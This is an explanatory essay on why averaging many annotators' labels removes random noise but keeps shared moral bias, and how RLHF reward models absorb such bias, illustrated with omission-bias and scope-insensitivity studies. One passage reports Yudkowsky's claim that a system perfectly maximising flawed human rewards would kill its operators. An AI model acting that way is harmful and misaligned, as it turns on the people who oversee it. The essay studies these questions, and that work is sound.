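# Shared moral bias and random noise in aggregated human labels

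## What is the argument that averaging leaves shared moral bias in place?

Many AI systems learn what people value from large collections of human judgments. Each recorded judgment of an item is a label, and the person who gives it is an annotator. Single annotators are unreliable, so developers combine many labels into one result by taking a mean, counting votes or fitting a model to all of them. This removes much of the error, but not errors that most annotators make in the same direction. When the judgments are moral, a system that learns from them can therefore learn the annotators' shared moral bias.

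Suppose a disease kills 10 of every 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents the disease completely, but its side effects kill 7 of every 10,000, and nobody can tell in advance which children those will be. A thousand annotators are asked separately whether a doctor should give the vaccine. Some misread the numbers and some click the wrong button, but these errors go both ways, so a majority vote cancels them out. Now suppose 700 annotators answer no, all because they think a doctor who gives the vaccine causes deaths, while a doctor who withholds it only lets the disease take its course. If the right answer is the one with fewer dead children, all 700 have made the same mistake. Asking 100,000 annotators would give a more precise estimate of the share who answer no, but that share would still be about 70%.

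The thousand annotators are invented, but psychologists have given real people nearly the same choice. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked 53 undergraduates for the highest rate of vaccine deaths at which a government should make such a vaccine compulsory. The disease again killed 10 in 10,000. Of the answers, 23% allowed no vaccine deaths, 57% set the limit between 1 and 8, and 9% set it at 9 or 10. The experimenters then specified that the children who died from the vaccine would have died from the disease anyway. The death counts stayed the same, yet 68% of the subjects tolerated a higher risk than before and only 4% a lower one. When the price of the vaccine rose fivefold, by contrast, four subjects became less willing to vaccinate, three became more willing, and the rest did not change. Averaging would nearly cancel the changes caused by price, but not those caused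 by which children died, because most of those went in the same direction.

The reasons subjects gave in a pilot study also leaned in one direction. Many were about responsibility; one subject wrote, "It would have been my fault if the child died from the vaccine."

The invented case exaggerates how common the bias is. In a second experiment, the average limit on vaccine deaths was about 5.5 per 10,000, so a vaccine that kills 7 would exceed it. But Ritov and Baron also report that most of their subjects showed no bias and that the effect comes from a substantial minority. A one-sided minority is enough to lower a mean, though a majority vote would overrule it. Connolly and Reb's *Omission bias in vaccination decisions* also disputes that reluctance to vaccinate shows a bias against acting.

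### The argument in premises

Stated in general terms, the argument runs as follows.

1. Labels contain error.
2. Some of the error is random and differs from one annotator to the next; some of it is shared and runs in one direction.
3. Aggregation removes the random error and leaves the shared error.
4. A system that learns to predict the aggregated labels learns the shared error too.
5. So more annotators make the system more exact about what people say, without bringing it closer to what the labels should measure.

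The target is what the labels should measure, and an error is a departure from it. Random noise is error that differs between annotators or occasions and has no common direction. Shared bias is error in the same direction across many annotators. Kitchen scales can have both kinds of error. If a hundred scales are each off by a different amount, some high and some low, the average of their readings will be close to the true weight. If the factory set the zero mark 20 grams too high on all of them, the average will also be 20 grams too high.

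Given those definitions, the claim that averaging leaves shared bias in place is a matter of arithmetic, and hardly anyone disputes it. How much shared bias moral labels contain is an empirical question, and whether it should be called bias is a philosophical one. Whether a trained system learns it depends on how training works.

Two candidates for shared moral bias matter most here. Omission bias means judging harm done by acting as worse than equal or greater harm allowed by not acting. In an earlier experiment that Ritov and Baron describe, a treatment would cure a disease but kill with probability 0.15, while the untreated disease killed with probability 0.20; in 13% of cases subjects still chose no treatment, because they did not want to be responsible for causing deaths. (With the two probabilities swapped, only 2% preferred the treatment.)

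Scope insensitivity means valuing an outcome almost the same even when the number affected changes greatly. The vaccine studies contain a mild example, although Ritov and Baron do not use the term. They told 40 subjects how many children in 100,000 the vaccine would kill and asked how deadly the flu would have to be before the subjects would vaccinate. When vaccine deaths rose a hundredfold, from 10 to 1,000, the average answer rose only about fourfold, from 2,584 flu deaths to 10,693. Subjects could answer with any number, and a few enormous answers can distort an average, so the exact ratio is not very reliable.

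### How a label becomes a training signal

A large language model starts out by learning to predict the next words of human text. That makes it fluent, and leaves it just as ready to continue a cruel text as a kind one. To push it towards answers that people approve of, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The method suits goals that people recognise more easily than they can define. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, lays out the simplest version in four steps:

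1. Annotators compare or rank answers that the model has produced, by some criterion such as harmfulness. Their choices form a preference dataset.
2. If several annotators judged the same answers, the developer aggregates their labels, for instance by majority rule.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give any answer a score.
4. The developer trains the language model by trial and error to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

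The annotators are no longer involved by the fourth step. Their judgment enters only through the reward model, which scores answers that no annotator saw.

A single comparison records only which answer won. To get from wins to scores, the standard reward model relies on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives it in the form that RLHF uses, which in simplified notation reads:

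$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

$A$ and $B$ are two answers to the same prompt, and $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that an annotator prefers $A$ to $B$. The reward model assigns the answers numerical rewards, $r(A)$ and $r(B)$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number $t$ into a value between 0 and 1, and $e$ is about 2.718. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. If $A$'s reward is higher by 1, the probability is about 0.73; if it is higher by 3, the probability is about 0.95. Training adjusts the rewards until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

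In the vaccine case, if 70% of annotators prefer the answer "withhold the vaccine", the best fit sets $r$ about 0.85 higher for that answer than for the alternative, because $\sigma(0.85)$ is roughly 0.7. The formula predicts a probability, so it can account for annotators who waver or slip, but it has no term for a mistake that most people make together. Such a mistake becomes part of $r$, where it can't be distinguished from a value that people really hold.

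The same gap appears in the formula for human feedback that *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes as the usual one at the time. Feedback is written as $y_i = f(\mathcal{H}, x_i, \epsilon_i)$, where $y_i$ is the feedback, $\mathcal{H}$ a human, $x_i$ the example under judgment and $\epsilon_i$ random noise. Because the formula includes only one human, differences between annotators have to count as noise, even where people really disagree. A mistake that all annotators share can only be part of $f$ and $\mathcal{H}$, which together produce the evaluations that the reward model is trained to imitate. Casper and colleagues call this formula misspecified and offer a richer one with many humans and contexts. They also warn that mistakes "can be correlated across annotators", for example when annotators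 who have to select text that satisfies certain constraints come to prefer evasive or empty answers.

Developers also collect explicitly moral labels. In *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), a proposal for self-driving vehicles, annotators choose which of two possible courses of a drive has the more ethically appropriate actions. A reward model is then fitted to their choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. If annotators judge a swerve that injures one person more harshly than a failure to brake that injures two, the fitted reward will be lower for the drive with the swerve.

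RLHF is only one part of training, which weakens the inference from biased labels to a biased system. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as one component of a longer process that also includes training on example answers and on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. A bias in the preference dataset is therefore only one of the influences on the model. But human judgment enters at other points too. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists constitutional AI, in which a model's outputs are judged against written principles, and the filtering of the text a model first learns from. It also warns that people who judge long and complex outputs under time pressure make errors that training then builds into the system. Leaving out the reward model changes little, because methods such as direct preference optimisation train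 the language model directly on the same comparisons.

### An error needs a target

The argument so far depends on the assumption that withholding the vaccine is a mistake. Ritov and Baron defend this assumption with a case in which someone must either kill five people or let ten die, all drawn at random from the same population. Each member of the population is then twice as likely to die if the person does nothing, and so would prefer the action. Someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die can reply that the 700 annotators were right. Neither averaging nor any other operation on the labels can settle this disagreement, because the labels contain no information about what they should measure.

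Developers often leave the target unstated. Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators can play, and each changes how to interpret the vaccine labels. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. The target is then whatever the designers would have said, so if they would have given the vaccine, they can overrule all 700 refusals without further argument. Annotators may instead provide evidence about some fact. If the fact is what the doctor ought to do, the refusals may well be a shared error. If it is what the community believes the doctor ought to do, and the annotators represent the community fairly, a 70% refusal rate is correct. Or annotators may hold a kind of authority, like a small legislature. Their votes then help decide how the system should behave and need not match any independent answer.

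The same thousand labels thus contain a large shared bias or none, depending on what the developer wanted them for. Developers often check the quality of their data by measuring how much annotators agree with one another. High agreement is good evidence that random noise is low, but it does not rule out shared bias, because annotators who all make the same mistake also agree.

Work on the problem often starts by assuming that there is a correct answer to aim for. *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), openly assumes that outputs have a quality that is "in-theory knowable", even if no annotator can see it at once. That assumption is modest for computer code, which works or fails, but it is the point in dispute in the vaccine example.

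### Where the argument comes from

Survey researchers and designers of measuring instruments have long made the statistical part of this argument, distinguishing error that a larger sample reduces from error that it does not. A leading question, for example, skews the average answer however many people respond. In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) apply this concern to AI, arguing that making systems act in line with observed human behaviour can unintentionally introduce statistical bias. Psychologists who study judgment added the claim that people's errors lean in a consistent direction, and supplied experiments such as those on vaccination.

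Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), connected systematic human error to learning from human feedback in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will end in disaster. Item 20 reads in part: "Human raters make systematic errors – regular, compactly describable, predictable errors." He concludes that a system that faithfully learns from human feedback learns "an unfaithful description of human preferences", with errors that are not random.

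The argument depends largely on the errors being "compactly describable". An error that follows a short rule, such as "people mark down harm that someone actively causes", is easy for a learning system to find, and finding it helps the system predict the labels. Yudkowsky argues that the best predictive explanation of human answers includes the errors. On this view, a better learner does not recover the value behind the mistake, because training rewards it for predicting the mistake.

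Item 20 covers more than moral bias. In it, Yudkowsky calls human operators "fallible, breakable, and manipulable" and claims that a system that perfectly maximised the rewards they assign would kill them. Even readers who accept the premise about systematic error disagree about how far that conclusion follows. One participant in a later dialogue, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, thinks "bias" is too mild a word because it suggests data that are roughly right, whereas he expects human ratings to be wildly wrong in many situations. The argument about averaging depends on neither his view nor Yudkowsky's forecast, because even a modest error survives aggregation if enough annotators share it.

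By 2026 this worry was part of ordinary research planning. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name biased and context-sensitive judgment as one of five bottlenecks in the human supervision of AI. In its agenda, UK AISI lists "moral blind spots" among the sources of systematic error in training signals, along with limited attention and flawed reasoning. It also asks whether pooling several annotators' answers, with more weight for the confident ones, could reduce such errors. Pooling could plausibly help with limited attention, since people overlook different things. But it would not remove a blind spot that the annotators share, and if they are confident in the resulting answers, the weighting would increase its effect.

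## What does averaging remove, and what does it leave?

When labels are numbers, a short calculation gives the amount of error that averaging removes. Let $\theta$ be the target for one item, and suppose that annotator $i$ gives the label

$$x_i = \theta + b + e_i$$

The shared bias $b$ is the same for every annotator. The individual error $e_i$ is random noise that averages zero, and knowing one annotator's error doesn't help predict another's. The variance of $e_i$, the average of its square, is $s^2$, so $s$ is roughly the size of a typical individual error.

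The mean of $n$ such labels, $\bar{x}$, misses the target by $b + \bar{e}$, where $\bar{e}$ is the mean of the individual errors. The square of that miss is $b^2 + 2b\bar{e} + \bar{e}^2$. The middle term has an expected value of zero, because $\bar{e}$ does. The last term has an expected value of $s^2/n$, because the variances of independent errors add up to $ns^2$, and dividing a sum by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$. That leaves

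$$E\big[(\bar{x} - \theta)^2\big] = b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

Only the second term contains $n$. If $b = 10$ and $s = 30$, the expected squared error is 100 + 900 = 1,000 with one annotator, 100 + 100 = 200 with nine, and 100 + 1 = 101 with 900. No number of annotators brings it below 100. The first eight added annotators remove 800 units of error, and the next 891 remove 99. Shared bias accounts for a tenth of the error with one annotator, half with nine, and 99% with 900.

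*Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, the opening of Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book *Noise*, illustrates the same split with the shots of four teams at a shooting arcade. The book's error equation, reproduced in Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, is the formula above with $n = 1$. Overall error equals bias squared plus noise squared, so the two squared terms count equally toward the error of a single judgment.

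In that interview Kahneman separates two meanings of "bias". One is an average error, which $b$ measures. The other is a psychological mechanism that causes systematic errors in one person's judgments. Such a mechanism produces a shared bias only if it pushes most people the same way. Football fans may all overrate their own team, but in a crowd drawn evenly from the supporters of every team, those errors would largely cancel.

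### When errors are correlated

The calculation assumed that individual errors are independent. Suppose instead that the errors of any two annotators have correlation $r$. The variance of the mean then includes a contribution from every pair of annotators as well as from every single one. There are $n$ single terms of size $s^2$ and $n(n-1)$ pair terms of size $rs^2$, and dividing their total by $n^2$ gives

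$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}) = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

As $n$ grows, the second part disappears and $rs^2$ remains. With $r = 0.1$, the remainder is $s^2/10$, which is the noise in the mean of ten people whose errors are uncorrelated. A million annotators whose errors correlate at 0.1 therefore do no better than those ten. *Leveraging Diversity*, a set of slides by the University of Michigan social scientist Scott Page, gives the general version, with separate terms for squared bias, average variance and average covariance.

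With $b = 10$ and $s = 30$ as before, the expected squared errors are:

| Annotators | From shared bias | From noise, $r = 0$ | Total, $r = 0$ | Total, $r = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 9 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 280 |
| 900 | 100 | 1 | 101 | 190.9 |
| No limit | 100 | 0 | 100 | 190 |

On any single item, correlated error looks just like shared bias, because most annotators miss on the same side. The difference appears over many items. Confusing wording may push answers up on one question and down on the next, so these errors cancel across a large set of questions even though they do not cancel across annotators. A bias against harmful action does not cancel across questions, because it pushes answers the same way every time a question sets action against inaction.

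Contact between people raises the correlation between their errors. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) found that when people can see one another's estimates, the estimates become more alike and the crowd can become less accurate. Developers can prevent this by having annotators work alone, but the errors of annotators who never meet may still be correlated because they have read the same news and grown up with the same proverbs.

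### Why a uniform bias adds no diversity

Page also gives an identity that he calls the Diversity Prediction Theorem. If $c$ is the mean of the crowd's judgments, then

$$(c-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-c)^2$$

The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus diversity, where diversity is the average squared distance of the judgments from their mean. The identity holds for any list of numbers, with no assumption about independence or chance.

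Suppose the target is 100 and three annotators answer 90, 100 and 110. Their mean is correct. The average individual squared error is about 67 and diversity is also about 67, so the crowd's error, which is the difference between them, is zero. Now suppose a shared bias adds 20 to every answer, giving 110, 120 and 130. The average individual error rises to about 467, but diversity stays at about 67 because the mean and every answer moved by the same amount. The crowd's error is now 400, the full square of the bias, because the identity subtracts only diversity and a uniform bias adds none.

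A developer can calculate diversity from the labels alone, but the other two terms require knowing the target.

Diversity can't be changed on its own, so the minus sign is not a reason to recruit a more diverse crowd. If the three original annotators had answered 70, 100 and 130, diversity would have risen from 67 to 600, but the average individual error would have risen too, and the crowd's error would have been no lower. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) makes this point and shows that the identity holds for a whole family of error measures, not just squared error. Romaniega (2023) likewise objects to "a basic mathematical error in advocating for diversity". Yudkowsky, in *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, complains that people use the identity as a reason to defer to the majority, when it is only a rearrangement of the split between bias and variance.

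Diversity helps when new annotators' errors run in the opposite direction to the existing ones. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) conclude in *When Is a Crowd Wise?* that the best judge to add to a crowd is the one who differs most from the others, and they compare this to hedging in a financial portfolio. Suppose a tenth annotator, with a bias of −50 and the same amount of noise, joins the nine who share a bias of +10. Alone, the tenth annotator would have an expected squared error of 3,400, against 1,000 for each of the others. But the average bias of the ten is +4, so the expected squared error of their mean is 106 (16 from bias and 90 from noise), compared with 190 if the tenth annotator had also had a bias of +10.

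The new annotator helps because their bias happens to offset the existing one. If nearly everyone shares the same bias, such annotators are hard to find, and a developer who doesn't know the correct labels can't tell them from annotators who are bad at the task.

### Votes

Many labels are verdicts rather than numbers: an answer is harmful or not, or the first answer is better than the second. The classic result for verdicts is the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and each voter independently picks the right one with probability $p$. For an odd number of voters $n$, the probability that the majority is right is

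$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $k$ voters are right, and the sum includes every $k$ that makes a majority. With three voters and $p = 0.6$, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right about 65% of the time. The majority is right about 75% of the time with 11 voters and about 98% with 101.

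By the same arithmetic, when $p$ is below one half, adding voters makes the majority more and more certain to be wrong. At $p = 0.4$, the majority is right about 25% of the time with 11 voters and 2% of the time with 101. In contrast, adding annotators to a biased mean never raises its expected squared error, though the improvement eventually becomes negligible.

Questions of this kind can be ordinary. Steyvers and Miller, in *Cognition and Collective Intelligence*, discuss a test that asked whether Chicago is the capital of Illinois. Most people will probably assume that a state's best-known city is its capital, and only a minority will know that the capital is Springfield. In the vaccine example of the previous section, 70% of a thousand annotators would withhold the vaccine. If the right answer is the one with fewer deaths, $p$ is 0.3.

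Good average accuracy can hide questions that most annotators get wrong. Suppose annotators are right 70% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest. Their overall accuracy is 62%, but a majority vote of 101 annotators would get almost every question in the first group right and almost every question in the second group wrong. If the second group consisted of the questions that set action against inaction, the errors in the aggregated labels would form a clear pattern, which the scattered mistakes of individual annotators would have partly obscured.

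Condorcet's theorem also needs independent voters. Fundação Bial's *Understanding the world collectively* gives three reasons to doubt that people are independent: they receive similar information, have a common history and culture, and have the same cognitive make-up. In the extreme case, where everyone always votes alike, the majority is right exactly as often as one person, however many vote. (Whether moral questions have right answers, so that $p$ refers to anything, is a separate dispute.)

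### The aggregation rule matters

So far every annotator has had the same bias, but in Ritov and Baron's vaccine experiments only a minority showed it. How much of a minority's bias remains depends on how the developer combines the labels.

Suppose the target rating for an item is 50. Sixty per cent of annotators give 50, and the other 40% share a bias that leads them to give 25. The mean is 40, so $b$ in the first formula is −10, although each annotator's own bias is either 0 or −25. The median, the middle rating in order, is 50. In a vote on whether the item deserves a rating above 40, the unbiased side would win by 60 to 40. The median and the majority vote therefore remove a minority's bias completely, while the mean only dilutes it. Once more than half of annotators share the bias, the median and the vote reflect it in full. With 55% biased, the mean falls slightly, to about 36, but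 the median drops to 25 and the biased side wins the vote.

Random noise makes the median less protective than this suggests. If the two groups' ratings scatter around 50 and 25, each with a standard deviation of 10, they overlap, and the median with 40% of raters biased falls to about 41.6, close to the mean.

Instead of taking a mean or a vote, some developers fit a model that estimates how reliable each annotator is. Steyvers and Miller compare this to grading a multiple-choice test whose answer key is missing. The model uses the typical answer in place of the key and gives more weight to the people who come closest to it across many questions. This works well for inattentive annotators, whose answers are erratic. But Steyvers and Miller regard the method as vulnerable when people agree because most of them use the same shortcut. If 70% of annotators share a bias, the model will rate them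 as the most reliable and give less weight to the 30% who lack it.

### An ox and a football season

The best-known success of averaging comes from a livestock show in Plymouth. Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, analysed 787 legible cards from a competition in which people paid sixpence to guess how much an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. He took the median as the crowd's answer, reasoning that a majority would reject any other figure as too high or too low. He reported a median of 1,207 pounds against a true weight of 1,198.

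Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's working papers and found that both numbers were slightly wrong: the median was 1,208 pounds and the true weight was 1,197. The mean, which Galton gave only when a correspondent asked about it, was also 1,197, so it was right to the pound while the median was 11 pounds too high. The median resists a biased minority, but it did worse here because the guesses were lopsided. The low guesses strayed further from the middle than the high ones, which pulled the mean down to the true weight.

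The ox guesses fit the first formula well. Their standard deviation was about 62 pounds, so if they were independent and free of shared bias, the mean of 787 of them should miss the true weight by about 2 pounds. A shared bias of even 10 pounds would probably have been visible. Page uses the same competition to illustrate his identity, with a crowd error of 0.6, an average individual error of 2,956.0 and a diversity of 2,955.4. The figures in Wallis imply a diversity nearer 3,800 and a crowd error of almost zero, but in both cases diversity offsets almost all the average individual error.

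The guesses may have shared so little bias because of the conditions of the contest or the expertise of the competitors. Galton thought that the fee and the prize made people try their best, and he noted that no oratory had swayed them. He compared the average competitor to an average voter. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, replied that most of them were probably butchers, farmers and other cattle men, who judged the meat on living animals as part of their job. People in that trade see the carcass weighed afterwards, so anyone who always guessed high would soon find out. Later studies have also found accurate crowds outside the cattle trade. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* mentions general knowledge questions, economic forecasts and identifying fraudulent websites.

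In a season-long experiment, a crowd of American football fans usually bet on the wrong side. The fans wagered more than $20,000 against point spreads, which bookmakers normally set. A bet on the favourite, the stronger team, wins only if that team wins by more than the spread. If the spread is 6.5 points, a bet on a favourite that wins by 3 loses. A well-set spread makes the two sides equally likely to pay, but Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011), in *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, raised the spreads so that favourites became the worse bet. A wise crowd should have moved to the underdogs. According to *Does the wisdom of crowds prevail when betting on football?* (2010), a press summary of the study, the fans chose favourites 89% of the time, and 83% of the time when they had been told that the spreads were too high.

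Simmons explains the mechanism in Data Colada's *How To Win A Football Prediction Contest*. Bettors first answer an easier question, which is who will win the game. Their answer is usually the favourite, and they rarely abandon that first impression. In a contest at the Wharton business school, every one of his human competitors also picked significantly more favourites than underdogs. Because everyone uses the same shortcut and it always favours the same side, the errors add up instead of cancelling.

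The bias grew over the season despite feedback. Simmons and colleagues suggest that the fans explained their wins and losses in ways that encouraged them to keep trusting intuition. Losing a bet reveals an error much less clearly than weighing a carcass does, because a sound bet also loses almost half the time. Larger crowds of real bettors do not appear less biased either. Shank, in *NFL Betting Biases, Profitable Strategies, and the Wisdom of the Crowd*, finds that the favourite's share of wagers rises as more people bet on a game, though this may partly reflect which games attract casual bettors.

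The bias depended on how the question was asked. When Simmons and colleagues had the crowd estimate by how many points one team would beat the other, instead of choosing a side against the spread, the predictions were unbiased. The shared bias $b$ can therefore be large for one question format and close to zero for another, even within the same group of people, so changing the format may reduce it.

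### A biased crowd against a single judge

Davis-Stober and colleagues reanalysed the football data and reached a more favourable conclusion, that the crowd's predictions were better than those of individuals in every condition of the experiment. They do not deny that the fans were biased or that the crowd was "not particularly accurate", but they use a different definition of wisdom, under which a crowd is wise if its combined judgment has no greater expected squared error than the judgment of a randomly chosen member.

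In the simple model at the start of this section, every crowd passes that test. The crowd's expected squared error is $b^2 + s^2/n$ and the random member's is $b^2 + s^2$, so the bias adds the same amount to both. With 900 annotators, the crowd's expected squared error is 101 and the random member's is 1,000, but the crowd still misses the target by about 10. Davis-Stober and colleagues prove a more general result, in which members may differ in bias and skill and the lone judge may be someone with a better record. A simple average can then do worse than the lone judge, but some set of weights fixed in advance always makes the crowd at least as good. They conclude that combining judgments is almost always preferable to relying on the single best member, unless that person can be identified with certainty.

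An exception is an annotator with no bias and a typical error of 9, whose expected squared error of 81 is lower than that of the crowd of 900. Such a person is easy to find in arithmetic, where anyone can check the answers, but to find one for moral labels, the developer would already need to know the target.

The guarantee also depends on using squared error, and Davis-Stober and colleagues warn that other measures can change their conclusions. This can happen, for example, when verdicts are scored as right or wrong. If the right answer in the vaccine example is the one with fewer deaths, a randomly chosen annotator has a 30% chance of being right, but the majority verdict of the thousand annotators is wrong.

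## Which moral biases do most people share?

A majority vote filters out a bias that only a minority of people have, but not one that most people share, so the share of people with a bias matters as much as its average size. Psychologists often report only the average. Their usual measure is Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual answers. Suppose people rate a harmful act, on average, half a standard deviation worse than an equally harmful omission, so that $d$ is 0.5. This could mean that everyone rates the act half a standard deviation worse, or that a quarter of people rate it two standard deviations worse and the rest see no difference. The mean label shifts by the same amount in both cases, but a majority vote can come out differently.

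### Acts and omissions that do equal harm

Some older experiments on omission bias report how many people showed the bias as well as the average response. In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) told 57 students about John, a club tennis player who has to face the far stronger Ivan Lendl in a final. At dinner the night before, John knows that the house salad dressing contains cayenne pepper and that Ivan is allergic to it. In one ending, John recommends the dressing to Ivan. In another, Ivan orders it without being prompted and John says nothing. In both endings, Ivan gets a stomach ache and John wins the match.

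The students rated John's morality in each ending, from 0 (not immoral) to −100. Thirty-seven of the 57 (65%) rated his silence less bad than his recommendation, and one did the reverse. In a second story, a witness to a car accident wants to protect the guilty driver, whom she knows. She either lies to the police or tells them nothing, and the innocent driver is fined. Here 39 students (68%) rated the silence less bad than the lie, and nobody rated it worse. Among students who rated the two endings differently, the gap averaged about 28 points but ranged from 1 to 70.

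Of the 26 students who showed the bias in the tennis story and gave clear answers to the questions about causes, 22 said that John did more to cause the outcome when he spoke, and that this justified their ratings.

A second experiment made it clearer that John would have acted if he had needed to. He is about to recommend the dressing when Ivan orders it himself. Of the 35 students who saw equal intentions in at least one story of this kind, 12 (34%) still judged the act worse, and none judged the omission worse. That was about half the share in the first experiment, but Spranca and colleagues point out that the stories also differed in other ways. For instance, the new versions left out the outcome and asked whether the two endings were equally immoral instead of asking for ratings.

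The share of people with the bias varies considerably between sets of questions, but the bias almost always runs in the same direction. Nearly all the students who did not judge the act worse judged the two endings equal.

When a labelling task forces annotators to say which ending is worse, those who see no difference have to guess, and their guesses will split about evenly. If 34% judge the act worse and the other 66% guess, the act gets about 67% of the votes. A minority's bias can therefore decide a majority vote when everyone else is indifferent. The minority loses only if enough of the others hold the opposite view.

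### When the omission does more harm

People can judge an act somewhat worse than an omission without accepting extra deaths to avoid acting. Spranca and colleagues tested this with a story about a runaway train, which a mechanic can switch to another track or leave alone. Three men are working at the bottom of one track and two at the bottom of the other. Subjects ranked four endings from best to worst. Of the 32 who gave usable answers, 21 (66%) ranked steering the train towards the three men as worse than letting it roll towards them, and none ranked it as better. But only two people (6%) preferred letting the train roll towards three men to steering it towards two.

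The treatment choice that Ritov and Baron describe comes from the same series of experiments and supports the same conclusion. (The harm was permanent brain damage in the original, but death in Ritov and Baron's summary.) Subjects rated each option from −100 to 100. Imagining themselves as physicians, they gave treatment with a 15% risk an average rating of 53 and inaction with a 20% risk an average of −38. With the risks swapped, they gave inaction 63 and treatment −52. They always rated the less harmful option much higher. Averaged over all the cases, inaction got a bonus of 16 points, which is enough to distort a mean rating but not to reverse the order of the two options.

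One way to read these results is to treat the bias as a handicap that each person gives to the act. Let $H_a$ be the harm from acting, $H_o$ the harm from not acting, and $w_i$ the handicap of person $i$. That person prefers not to act when

$$H_o < H_a + w_i$$

Everyone with a positive $w_i$ prefers the omission when the harms are equal, but when the omission does more harm, only people whose $w_i$ exceeds the difference do. In the train story, about two thirds of subjects have a positive $w_i$, but very few have one that exceeds the harm of putting a man at risk.

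The vaccine experiments show the same pattern, with larger biases. In Ritov and Baron's first experiment, 80% of subjects would have rejected a vaccine that kills 9 children for every 10 it saves from the disease, while only 23% would have rejected one that kills 1. The 80% figure is hard to reconcile with their remark that most subjects show no bias. A majority vote would fail to minimize deaths when the two harms are close, but not when they are far apart.

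Some of that 80% may have wanted a margin of safety. But when the vaccine killed only children who would have died anyway, 47% accepted the highest risk, compared with 9% in the ordinary condition, and caution about the numbers can't explain that difference.

Ritov and Baron also found a related bias that most subjects shared. They asked 30 students to suppose that some children were especially vulnerable to the vaccine, but that no available test could identify them. This made 18 students less willing to vaccinate and only 3 more willing. When the students heard of a group especially vulnerable to the flu, 8 became less willing and 10 more willing, so the changes nearly cancelled out.

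### Is the effect general?

Connolly and Reb's 2003 paper questioned whether the vaccine studies support a general omission bias. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) summarises the objections. Vaccination is a complicated social and moral problem, and some people hold fixed beliefs about any risk of death. Balancing one probability against another is also hard, so a plain choice between vaccinating and not vaccinating might measure attitudes better. The effect might also depend on subjects seeing an act and an omission side by side.

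Jamison and colleagues tested the last objection in a preregistered replication, fixing their plan before they collected data. They gave the tennis and witness stories to 313 Americans online, and each person read only one ending of each story. Those who read about the act rated it as more immoral than others rated the omission, with $d$ = 0.45 for the tennis player and 0.47 for the witness. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader of the act would give a harsher rating than a random reader of the omission about 63% of the time. FORRT's *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists this as the only replication of the 1991 paper and as successful.

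The new design answers one objection but raises another, because readers of a single ending also saw more intention behind the act ($d$ = 0.28 in the tennis story and 0.58 in the witness story). Stronger intent is an ordinary reason to judge someone more harshly. The original design had each person compare both endings, which kept people aware of the intention. Each design addresses a weakness of the other, so the two results together are better evidence than either alone. The replication can't show what share of people have the bias, because nobody rated both endings, and it provides no evidence about vaccines.

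The opposite bias, a preference for acting, also exists. Ritov and Baron mention that people in positions of responsibility can show it. But when Spranca and colleagues had subjects decide as a public health official, the average bonus for inaction was 23 points, compared with 11 for a physician and 14 for a patient. The differences between roles were not statistically reliable, but subjects favoured inaction on average in all three. Across the six treatment cases, ten of the 48 subjects more often favoured a harmful omission and one more often favoured a harmful act. In a 2004 paper, Baron and Ritov defended the omission effect and, according to Jamison and colleagues, speculated that it would be unlikely to disappear when subjects became aware of it.

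Part of the disagreement may come from using one name for two tendencies. In *The omission strategy*, DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011) separate a person's own tendency to choose omissions from the tendency to condemn other people's acts more than their omissions. They propose that the second tendency explains the first. Labels are often judgments of other people's conduct, so the second is more relevant to them. It is also what the replication measured.

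The format of the question also matters. Bartels (2008) found that when people evaluated both choices at once, their approval depended on the total harm but not on whether someone did the harm or allowed it. This seems to contradict the results from the tennis story, where the bias was strong even though subjects saw the endings together. A possible reason is that the harms in the tennis story were equal, so the only difference subjects could find between the endings was whether the person acted.

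### One number at a time

Scope insensitivity depends even more on what people can compare. In the best-known example, a survey from the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop migrating birds from dying in oil ponds. One group read about saving 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average answers were about $80, $78 and $88.

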